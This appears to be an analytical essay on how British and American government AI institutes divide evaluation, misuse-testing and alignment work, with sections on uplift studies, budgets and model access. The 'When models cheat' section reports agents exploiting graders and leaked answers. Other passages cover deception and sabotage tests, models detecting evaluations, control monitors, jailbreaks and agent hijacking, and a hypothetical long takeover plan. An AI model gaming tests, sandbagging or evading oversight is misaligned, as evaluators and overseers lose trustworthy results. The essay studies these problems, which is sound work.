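AISI's hierarchical Bayesian models, which pool results from related tasks and models, are closely related to the mixed models that NIST recommends. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agent succeeds in one of two attempts at a task. Two attempts are too few to estimate its success rate reliably. But if similar agents have succeeded about 70% of the time on similar tasks, the evaluator might count that history as ten earlier attempts, seven of them successful. Adding the new results gives eight successes in 12 attempts, or an estimate of 67%. A full hierarchical model would estimate from the data how much weight to give the earlier results.

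The method works well only if the new agent resembles the earlier ones. If it is a big advance, or deliberately does badly on the test, the earlier results will bias the estimate. Governments most want to test new models, so AISI can't replace careful testing with statistics.

The similarity between AISI and NIST suggests that a measurement tradition only partly explains why governments work on evaluation. Anyone who has to tell a minister whether a model is dangerous needs to know how far to trust the test. The tradition seems to have more effect on how the institutions use their methods. NIST writes general guidance for anyone who tests AI, while AISI develops methods largely for its own tests and then shares them. Britain also influences the other governments. The international network's guidance refers evaluators to Inspect, AISI's testing software, for ready-made benchmarks.

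### Measuring uplift

Benchmarks test a model by itself, but most misuse involves a person. In November 2026, CAISSI published draft guidance on measuring uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person can do. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The subject suits a standards agency because uplift studies are difficult to compare.

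The definition alone leaves a lot open, since uplift depends on what people would otherwise have used. The international network describes it as improvement relative to a "status quo", such as searching the internet. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead compared two AI models in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

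Random assignment makes it less likely that one group did better because its members were more skilled. But METR's figure is the advantage of one model over another, not over working without AI. A study that compared Fable 5 with an internet search would measure something else, even if both results were called uplift. METR's pilot also used a single task, so it has the same problem as a benchmark with too few questions.

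Uncertainty is a bigger problem in studies with people than in benchmarks. Suppose 20 people attempt a task with AI and 20 without it, and 50% of the first group succeed compared with 30% of the second. The standard error of that 20-point difference is about 15 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 points worse with AI to 50 points better. Researchers would need far more people to be confident in the result, and people with the right background are expensive to recruit.

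Uplift results also go out of date. A 2025 laboratory study found that AI models did little to help novices with work relevant to recovering a virus from genetic material. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on experience was not the only obstacle. A 2026 model chose the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had chosen the wrong ones.

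The original finding may have been accurate for the models people used, but it is weak evidence about newer ones. Chemists rarely have this problem, because lead behaves the same way from one year to the next. AI evaluators have to keep repeating their studies or find a cheaper test that predicts the results. They could check whether a model's advice is accurate, though a novice may not be able to follow even correct advice.

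Some of the most useful data for these studies is confidential. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without handing it over. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the research should help evaluators run rigorous tests when the data, model or benchmark must stay private. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, including ones for measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity.

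### When models cheat

Unlike a water sample, an AI agent with internet access can search for the answers to a test. CAISI built a tool to look for cheating in the records of its past evaluations. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two kinds. Sometimes a model found information that gave away the solution, and sometimes it exploited a weakness in the automatic grading, for example by getting a program to pass its checks without fixing the fault.

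On two public benchmarks, each kind of cheating produced a successful result in at most 0.3% of the records. On one of CAISI's own cyber benchmarks, the figure was 4.8%. The true rates could be higher, because the tool may have missed some cases. Most scores would barely change if evaluators removed the cases CAISI found, but an error of nearly five points could change the order of two closely matched models.

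Other researchers have found larger effects. NIST's *Background* to the findings mentions that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to a website that hosted many benchmarks. In another study, researchers gave models versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

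Cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intended rules. Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators read the records of each test, close loopholes, state the rules clearly and agree on what agents may do. If one laboratory allows internet access and another doesn't, they are giving different tests even if the questions are identical.

CAISI's definition of cheating shows how the measurement tradition narrows a question. Under this definition, a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a test should measure and how the test works, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking the rules. NIST explains that only the evaluator's intent matters for validity. It calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of their instructions a separate and important issue, but does not discuss it further.

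CAISI's choice was reasonable because its evaluators could fix a faulty test without first determining what a model understands. An alignment team would also want to train the model not to cheat.

### What measurement cannot settle

A government could measure exactly how good a model is at hacking and still have no way to make it safer. The Princeton researchers noted that an aircraft system has to meet reliability targets before it enters service, but CAISI's guidance is voluntary, so a company can still release a model after a bad result.

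Another objection is that researchers still dispute some of the most important concepts. Unlike chemists measuring lead, they don't agree on what they are measuring when they test an AI system for deception. A loose definition would require only that the system make a false statement. A stricter one would also require evidence, perhaps from its internal activity, that the system represents the statement as false, and a still stricter one would require that it made the statement in order to mislead someone. A model that repeats a common myth would count as deceptive only under the loosest definition, so the choice of definition could greatly change the measured rate. More test questions and better statistics would not show which definition is right.

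Measurement science can at least clarify the disagreement. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), researchers at MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech advise evaluators to decide whether a claim concerns a criterion, roughly an outcome they can observe directly, or a construct, an abstract quality they have to infer. The claim that a model gave a false answer in 12% of conversations concerns a criterion, while the claim that the model is deceptive concerns a construct and needs much more support. Two laboratories can agree on the 12% figure and still disagree about whether the model is deceptive.

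A field doesn't always need a settled concept before it can measure anything useful. Reliable thermometers existed more than a century before a good theory of heat, and their measurements helped physicists develop one. Tests of deception could help refine the concept of deception in the same way. The comparison has a weakness, though, because some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem that doesn't arise in measuring temperature.

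The best reply to both objections is that alignment research depends on measurement too. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced deception in small models, but that result is only as reliable as the benchmarks used to measure deception. A company that trains a model to be honest needs a valid test to tell whether the model has become honest or has only learned to pass the test.

This reply makes a good case for measurement science but a weaker one for what governments have produced so far, because the international network's guidance omits the behavioural tests that alignment claims need most. AISI's planned tests for sabotage and deliberate underperformance come closer to meeting that need.

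Such tests also raise hard statistical problems. Suppose a model sabotages one task in a thousand. An evaluator who watches it do 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, the evaluator would need to see about 3,000 tasks with no sabotage. Even then, the result would apply to real use only if the tasks were representative and the model did not behave differently when it detected a test.

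## Whether the division follows comparative advantage

Staff who spend months watching a model for rare acts of sabotage can't spend those months on alignment research. A group has a comparative advantage in testing if it gives up less alignment research per test than another group would, even if the other group is better at testing.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In one staff-year, a government team can produce four misuse tests or one alignment result, while a company team can produce six of either.

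| Team | Misuse tests per staff-year | Alignment results per staff-year | Cost of one misuse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 4 | 1 | ¼ of an alignment result |
| Company | 6 | 6 | 1 alignment result |

The company team is better at both misuse testing and alignment research. But the government gives up only a quarter of an alignment result for each misuse test it runs, while the company gives up a whole one, so the government should specialise in misuse tests.

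Suppose each team has one staff-year and splits it equally between testing and alignment research. The government produces two tests and half an alignment result, and the company produces three of each, for a total of five tests and 3.5 results. If the government only runs tests, it produces four. The company then needs to produce only one to keep the total at five, which leaves it time for five alignment results, 1.5 more than the two teams produced before.

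The government wouldn't lose this advantage just by getting better at alignment. If its team could produce three alignment results a year, it would give up three-quarters of a result for each test it ran, still less than the company would give up. The advantage would switch to the company only if the government's team could produce more than four results a year.

The number of tests needed also matters. If two were enough, the government team could finish them in half a year and should spend the rest of the year on alignment. Comparative advantage is therefore not a reason for governments to avoid alignment research altogether.

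### What each group has

Nobody has measured the real costs, but the groups' assets give some idea of where each one's costs are likely to be low.

| Group | What it has that the others mostly lack | Work that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Classified knowledge of threats, security agencies as partners, independence from developers | Misuse tests and checks on companies' claims |
| Companies | Full access to frontier models, large-scale training | New training methods and monitoring of real use |
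| Academics | Time, theory, freedom to choose topics | Mathematical foundations and unfashionable ideas |

Companies acknowledge governments' expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits allied governments with deep expertise in national security and metrology. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to governments' "unique capabilities". Companies have reasons to flatter governments that might regulate them, so the flaws that government testers found are better evidence of that expertise.

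CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI's team first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

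AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, although those safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. AISI succeeded partly because OpenAI gave it models with some protections removed and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. A government would find far less without that cooperation.

Companies' main asset is access to their own models. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist until he left in 2026 to found the non-profit Resolution, thinks some research is easiest to do inside a company. His examples in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) are work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. Outsiders can study smaller open-weight models instead, but may miss problems that appear only in larger ones.

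Academics can work on ideas that might take years to produce results and aren't needed for any product. AISI's Alignment Project makes use of this freedom by funding work in fields such as cryptography, economic theory and cognitive science. OpenAI says a typical grant from the project is between £50,000 and £1 million.

Academics' advantage in theoretical research may be shrinking, however. A proof used to need little more than a mathematician's time, but AI can now do much of the work for anyone who can pay for it. Resolution plans to spend heavily on automated research and argues that small organisations will struggle to match that spending. It also expects companies may refuse to share their newest models with groups with weak security. Having time for long projects is also worth less if Irving is right that superintelligence could arrive in two or three years.

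### Why governments favour misuse

One reason for governments to write some tests themselves is that they can't share everything they know about attackers with companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that some intelligence may be too sensitive to share because it could reveal classified sources or methods. Government staff with the right clearance can use this intelligence to design a test without disclosing where it came from.

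Governments also had experts on weapons, crime and espionage long before they had AI institutes. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier to help detect nuclear misuse of its models. The company has used it on real conversations with Claude, and early data suggested it worked well. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's staff include former weapons inspectors and code breakers. No government has comparable experience with deceptive AI, so an alignment team has to start almost from nothing.

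Misuse tests are also easier to act on. A minister who learns that a model can break into company networks can warn businesses to improve their defences, but could do little this year with a theorem about AI debate, however important.

Finally, governments often trust one another's findings more than those of private groups. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Irving said that AISI would combine its own research with work by METR or Apollo Research and present both to other governments. He said those governments gave the combined research much more attention than they would have given either non-profit alone.

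This applies to alignment findings too, so it is a better explanation of why governments do research than of why they choose to study misuse. The case for specialisation applies among governments as well as between governments and companies. Irving advises other national institutes to do enough research to build technical skill, but not to try to evaluate every risk.

### AISI's hardest cyber test

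The best recent example of government strength in misuse testing is Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network on which testers can safely try out attacks). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, says the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a way into a business network without help. AISI built a weak route into its earlier ranges for models to discover, but deliberately left this one without any.

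Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI gave it no guidance beyond the goal, which was to recover a scrambled version of the administrator's password for the research systems.

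Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

One run by GPT-6.2 Astra took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two models that solved Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. As recently as April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

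The test was easier than an attack on a well-run company in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to attacks, and that one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and so skip a stage of the attack.

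If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs would give AISI 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network was above about 78%. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about how often the model could break into other networks.

The government's contribution was partly expertise. OpenAI could hire SpecterOps too, but AISI, as part of the British government, can draw on the NCSC's secret knowledge of attackers, which OpenAI can't. AISI's independence probably mattered more. The results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. A sceptic might suspect a company of exaggerating a model's power to impress customers, or of playing it down to avoid restrictions, but AISI has neither motive.

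AISI can also compare companies. It expects to test other developers' models, whereas OpenAI would find it hard to persuade a rival to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

Zero Energy shows that AISI is good at misuse testing, but it doesn't prove a comparative advantage. That would require knowing what the same people could have achieved in five months of other research. The result also suggests that useful tests are becoming more expensive. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If models beat each new test soon after it is built, testers have to keep building harder ones. But companies' own tests also become too easy, so their costs may rise just as much.

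### How the work changes with the risk

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving places risks on a spectrum from those already present to those that have yet to appear, and argues that an outside institute's work changes depending on where a risk falls. This explanation is more detailed than a simple split between misuse and alignment.

For nearer-term risks such as biological misuse, developers broadly agree on what an attacker might do and have already put defences in place, so AISI can concentrate on breaking them. This work suits AISI, which has security experts and no stake in the product.

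People disagree about how likely loss of control is and how it would happen. When AISI began its research on AI control, no developer had defences against loss of control that AISI could attack, so one team of researchers had to build a simulated defence for another to try to defeat. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors similar to that simulated defence for their own systems, which gives outsiders real defences to test.

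Irving calls alignment "subtler still". Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't attack defences that haven't been invented or observe failures in models that don't exist yet. They have to rely more on theory and on small experiments meant to imitate future problems.

A government's comparative advantage can change even if its staff stays the same. Control research looked like speculative laboratory work when AISI began it, but it becomes more like ordinary safeguard testing as companies adopt defences. A government that had waited for companies to adopt those defences before studying control would have known less about how to test them.

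#### The view Irving abandoned

Irving once accepted something close to the usual division of labour. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he described his new job as technical work motivated by policy, in contrast to direct technical work on safety. He thought governments could help developers coordinate, because market forces constantly push even well-meaning companies to favour speed over caution. When he arrived that April, most of AISI's technical work consisted of evaluations.

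At the time, he believed that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do was better suited to a company, which had more computing power and deeper access to models. In 2026 he called this "a bad take". By then he thought that research needing a company's resources was only one part of the field, and that people inside companies easily mistake it for the most important part.

He also distinguishes two reasons why AISI's work can be valuable. One is that AISI is part of the government, which matters for misuse testing with the NCSC, for example. The other is simply that AISI is an independent organisation with talented researchers. Alignment theory is mostly valuable for the second reason, since a university or non-profit could do it too.

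Irving now thinks many safety researchers at companies should move to governments or non-profits, though he says it would probably be bad if all of them left. His argument depends on diminishing returns. Companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than elsewhere. The worked example leaves this out because it treats every staff-year as equally productive. A company's first alignment researcher might well achieve more than a government's first, while its hundredth achieves less.

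### Has company safety research become too narrow?

Resolution's founders, including Irving, argue that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all seem to rely on training models to have a good character, having models help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work but sees no strong argument that it will.

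He worries most that evidence from today's models may not apply to systems that exceed human abilities. He gives the example of an AI trained to beat a weak Go player, which learns tricks that work against that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. A model that learns its human judges' blind spots could fail in the same way. Companies can fix a model that turns out less capable than they hoped, but they may not get the chance to fix a very powerful one that turns out to be misaligned.

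Irving thinks companies do hardly any theory because experimenting and keeping what works has served machine learning researchers so well for decades. He also blames company culture and "a dose of groupthink".

Most of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted fell into two categories, which gives Irving some support, but the categories were broad and the count ended in mid-2024. Companies also disagree more than "too few bets" suggests. Irving himself notes that Anthropic tries to give its models general virtues and a few firm rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and emphasizes deference to people more. Google DeepMind has done theoretical work on debate.

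Irving's own career provides another counterexample, in which theorists at AISI took up a problem that a company's experiments had uncovered. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired, tested debate by asking people to argue over the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. She fixed several flaws in the method before getting stuck on arguments too complicated to refute, one of the main obstacles to debate.

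#### What company researchers think

No company researcher seems to have answered the charge of narrowness directly. The closest reply is OpenAI's announcement of its grant to The Alignment Project, which predates Irving's criticism. OpenAI argued that companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but acknowledged that in many kinds of useful research, "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It wanted outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. This is fairly close to Irving's position, although OpenAI did not suggest that its own research was too narrow.

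Others at the companies disagree with Irving about the risk itself. He recalls arguing around 2018 with Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving was less confident. He later saw an experimental DeepMind model avoid racism when it answered factual questions but write racist poetry, because its safety training had not covered poems. A more capable model might avoid racism in poems too without being trained to, but Irving doesn't think developers should depend on that.

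According to Irving's interviewer, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind is less worried for a different reason. Shah expects companies to train models mostly on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be a useful strategy. Irving replies that a model could write a years-long plan in one week and then carry it out through many tasks that each take less than a week.

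These disagreements affect who has the comparative advantage in alignment. If lessons from current models carry over to much stronger ones, the most valuable alignment research probably needs access to the newest models, and companies should do most of it. If they don't, that access is less valuable, and a theorist at a university or government institute may produce results that are just as useful. This problem doesn't appear in the invented example because every "alignment result" there counts equally.

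### Where the theory fails

The example also assumes that a test is equally useful whoever runs it. A company's test of its own model doesn't replace an independent one, even if the company can run it faster and with better access, because readers can't easily tell whether the company chose a weak test or stopped looking too soon. A developer can't test its own model independently, so governments have a good reason to test it. That reason doesn't depend on comparative advantage, and it also applies to non-profits such as METR.

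A government's advantage in independent testing is limited when it depends on developers for access to their models. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release. AISI can still find problems after release, but too late for the company to fix the safeguards before launch.

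Another problem is that the groups have no prices to coordinate their work. In ordinary trade, a country that makes cloth cheaply can sell it and buy wine, and producers can see from prices when either is scarce. Nobody sells alignment results to governments in exchange for misuse tests. The gains from specialising therefore depend on both sides doing their part. If the government team in the example spends its whole year on tests while the company works on its next product, together they produce four tests and no alignment research.

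Several arrangements do a little of what prices would do. Under voluntary agreements, companies give AISI access to their models and get help with their safeguards in return. Grants can direct researchers towards neglected problems. Laws could also assign roles. OpenAI wants the US federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through CAISI. That would give the testing to the government, which has the security expertise, but OpenAI also has an interest in replacing differing state rules with a single national system.

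None of these arrangements shows how many misuse tests the world should give up for one more alignment result. Some duplication is also useful because tests are not all alike. OpenAI and AISI tested the same biological safeguards, and AISI found weaknesses that remained after OpenAI's own work.

AISI's alignment research is the hardest to fit into a strict division of labour. Irving mentions a study in which AISI researcher David Africa found that training a model to be consistent can accidentally make its written reasoning harder to follow. AISI has also found that training open-weight models in situations where they can cheat for rewards can make them behave badly in other ways, and Anthropic found a similar effect in its own research. This kind of work doesn't require secret intelligence, and at least some of it doesn't require a company's newest models.

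The institute's grants fit comparative advantage more easily. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first projects under The Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million in total. A government can be good at bringing together funders, reviewers and researchers even if its own staff would take longer to do the research. OpenAI gave similar reasons for contributing to AISI's fund instead of setting up a new programme.

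As AISI gained money and staff, it moved from mostly evaluations in 2024 into control and alignment. A strict reading of comparative advantage implies that it should have spent all of the new resources on more tests. The move could still be efficient if further tests had become less useful, or if AISI's alignment researchers were unusually productive, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell. CAISSI's concentration on tests and standards fits the theory better, although its mandate largely requires this.

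## How staff, pay, computing power and model access limit government research

Governments may take up control and alignment research once they have the means, which would explain AISI's move into it from evaluations more simply than comparative advantage does. If so, institutes that do little of this research probably lack researchers, computing power or access to models.

### Money and staff

AISI's annual funding is £66 million, or about $88 million. That is almost six times the funding of the American centre, CAISI, even including CAISI's federal loan, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

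NIST also does AI research outside the centre. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's instructions to spend at least $55 million on NIST's AI research and measurement science and up to $10 million on expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 on an older page of its website. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a newsletter's summary of an interview with Geoffrey Irving, puts AISI's total staff at about 200. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI would then have fewer than about 65 people, or fewer than about 35 if Transformer was comparing only technical staff.

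In May 2026, IFP estimated the cost of the jobs that the AI Action Plan had given CAISI. A minimal version of CAISI would need $26 million a year, and one that could do everything would need $84 million. Each technical employee would cost about $350,000 including overheads, so the $10 million from Congress would pay for about 28 people and nothing else. IFP thought the minimal version would be too small to work with DARPA, the agency the White House wanted to lead research on interpretability and control.

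Even $84 million may be too low. IFP assumed that most tests could run for many years before they needed major updates, which would free the people who built them for other work. The quick defeat of AISI's Zero Energy range suggests that tests will need major updates sooner than IFP assumed.

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in the 2027 fiscal year. In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. Transformer reported that a House rule had set a $20 million ceiling.

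The United States could afford to spend far more on CAISI, which is short of money largely because the government has chosen not to provide it. IFP calculated that the centre would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on AISI.

### Pay and hiring

AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The standard US federal pay scale has almost the same maximum, which was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. IFP argued that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than that to compete with industry. Special hiring rules allow it to do so.

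The Star reports that many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and that some describe their time at the institute as a government "tour of duty". Someone who gave up a $2 million package for AISI's top rate would take a pay cut of about 90%.

Conflict-of-interest rules can cost people even more. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion.

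Low pay hasn't kept all the best people away. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Pay probably has more effect on how many such people a government can hire and how long they stay. If many leave after a couple of years, that would disrupt a ten-year theory programme more than a test that takes five months to build.

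An institute also needs to hire quickly enough to use its budget. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another unit in AISI's department, builds AI tools for the civil service. It spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, mainly because of recruitment delays, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025). In June 2025 it had 46 employees instead of the promised 70.

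The AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have largely avoided this. It credits a "unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a startup. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased because people gave the institute more freedom once it produced results.

The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISSI can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too because he didn't yet know what the right number was.

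### Computing power

AISI describes its computing resources as substantial but gives no figure on its website. For CAISI, IFP set computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or just under $6 million of the $84 million.

That is very little by the standards of AI companies. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $100 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent $5.6 million on the final training run for its 2024 model V3, which was cheap for its abilities. Even a fully funded CAISI could therefore have paid for about one such run a year, but not for the experiments that come before it.

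The budgets above rule out some alignment research. To find out how a change in training affects a frontier model's values, researchers would ideally train the model several times, changing one thing each time, but no government institute could afford that.

But many useful training experiments are much smaller. Anthropic's automated researchers trained each small model for about half an hour on one chip, and AISI has done its own training experiments on open-weight models. A government that lacks computing power can still do alignment research, though it will find it hard to check whether results from small models hold for the largest ones.

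Academics have the same problem. The House committee also voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. Obernolte worried that advanced research might otherwise take place only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

### Access to models

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation.

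American testing is voluntary too. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November it published results from its tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biology, cyber skills, software development and safeguards. Its testers got past the safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public.

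AISI has gained quite a lot of model access through companies' goodwill. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. According to IFP, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks didn't have Mythos weeks after its release.

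Companies have also let AISI test models with some protections removed. In December 2025 AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research agreement.

However, this access can stop at short notice. AISI lost early access to new models for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked companies to withhold them. AISI's researchers also aren't told how the leading models are trained, according to The Star.

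How much these limits matter depends on the research:

| Research | What it needs | Can a government institute do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of what a model can do | Ordinary access, or early access before release | Yes |
| Attacks on safeguards | Details of the defences, and versions with some switched off | Yes, if the company cooperates |
| Interpretability | The model's weights and internal activity | Yes, on open-weight models |
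| Small training experiments | An open-weight model and a few chips | Yes |
| Training experiments at frontier scale | A company's training methods and computing power | No |
| Alignment theory | Specialists and, increasingly, AI models to assist them | Yes |

A government team could do interpretability research on fairly advanced models without any company's permission, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests. But without a closed model's weights, the team can't use interpretability to inspect that model before release, when a government would most want to know whether it was hiding something.

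### Irving's departure and Resolution

In May 2026 Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving because he wanted to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for his family. He called AISI his favourite job so far, planned to stay on as an adviser, and encouraged other senior researchers to apply for his post.

He then helped found Resolution, the non-profit that plans to automate much of its alignment research. The other founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's Alignment Team, and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution said more of AISI's alignment researchers would join. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

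The founders gave two reasons for working independently instead of joining an AI company. They expected it to be easier to speak out if their research showed that alignment was very difficult, and they didn't want to be drawn into the few approaches that companies favour. They weren't explaining why some of them had left government. They wanted one large organisation so that people working on different theories could exchange ideas every day, and to spread the cost of security across many projects.

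In their published reasons for leaving, the founders don't blame AISI's pay, budget or management. Their departures don't prove that alignment research can't succeed inside government. But their plan was expensive, because automated research uses AI models heavily. Resolution hoped to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if the early work went well.

Resolution got the first part within weeks, a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* says $52 million of the money depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs.

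The table compares the grant with public funding, at about $1.33 to the pound.

| Funding | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution's grant | $160 million | $160 million |
| AISI's extra money, announced October 2026 | £120 million | $160 million |
| AISI's annual budget | £66 million | $88 million |
| The Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme | £27 million | $36 million |
| CAISSI's 2026 appropriation | $10 million | $10 million |

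These sums cover different periods, and AISI's budget pays for all its research, not only alignment, so the Alignment Project is the closest comparison. According to AISI, the project's funding had grown from about £15 million to £27 million by February 2026 with the help of new partners. OpenAI also contributed, so not all of the money was public. Coefficient Giving has promised a single organisation more than four times what AISI and its partners raised for alignment researchers around the world.

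The AI Security Institute (AISI) still does alignment work, but the number of people left on the team does not appear to be public. In October 2026, its *Current openings* page listed one job under "Alignment", leading a new group on the risks of AI agents. The advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, says the group will work closely with the alignment team and names Irving as an adviser. The group will look beyond "traditional alignment and control work" for measures that the British government is well placed to take, with help from national security experts.

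The vacancy is for a different kind of research from the mathematical work on debate that Irving championed, though one vacancy is weak evidence of a change in direction. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page says applications for the grant programme are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it should avoid overstretching them. Running a grant programme takes up staff time, but grants can also help AISI work around a staff shortage by letting it support mathematicians and other specialists who would never leave a university for a government job.

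### Would more capacity mean more alignment research?

If capacity is the main limit, the institutes with the most resources should do the most alignment research. A comparison of AISI and CAISI supports this. AISI, which has far more money and staff, built an alignment team, while CAISI published no alignment research in the small sample of government papers. Both date from November 2023, so age doesn't explain the difference.

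CAISI's small size may also have limited its testing. Transformer found that the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

But the two bodies also have different mandates, and CAISI's leaves out alignment theory. That Christiano worked at CAISI suggests the obstacle was not a complete lack of expertise, although one expert is not enough to staff a research programme.

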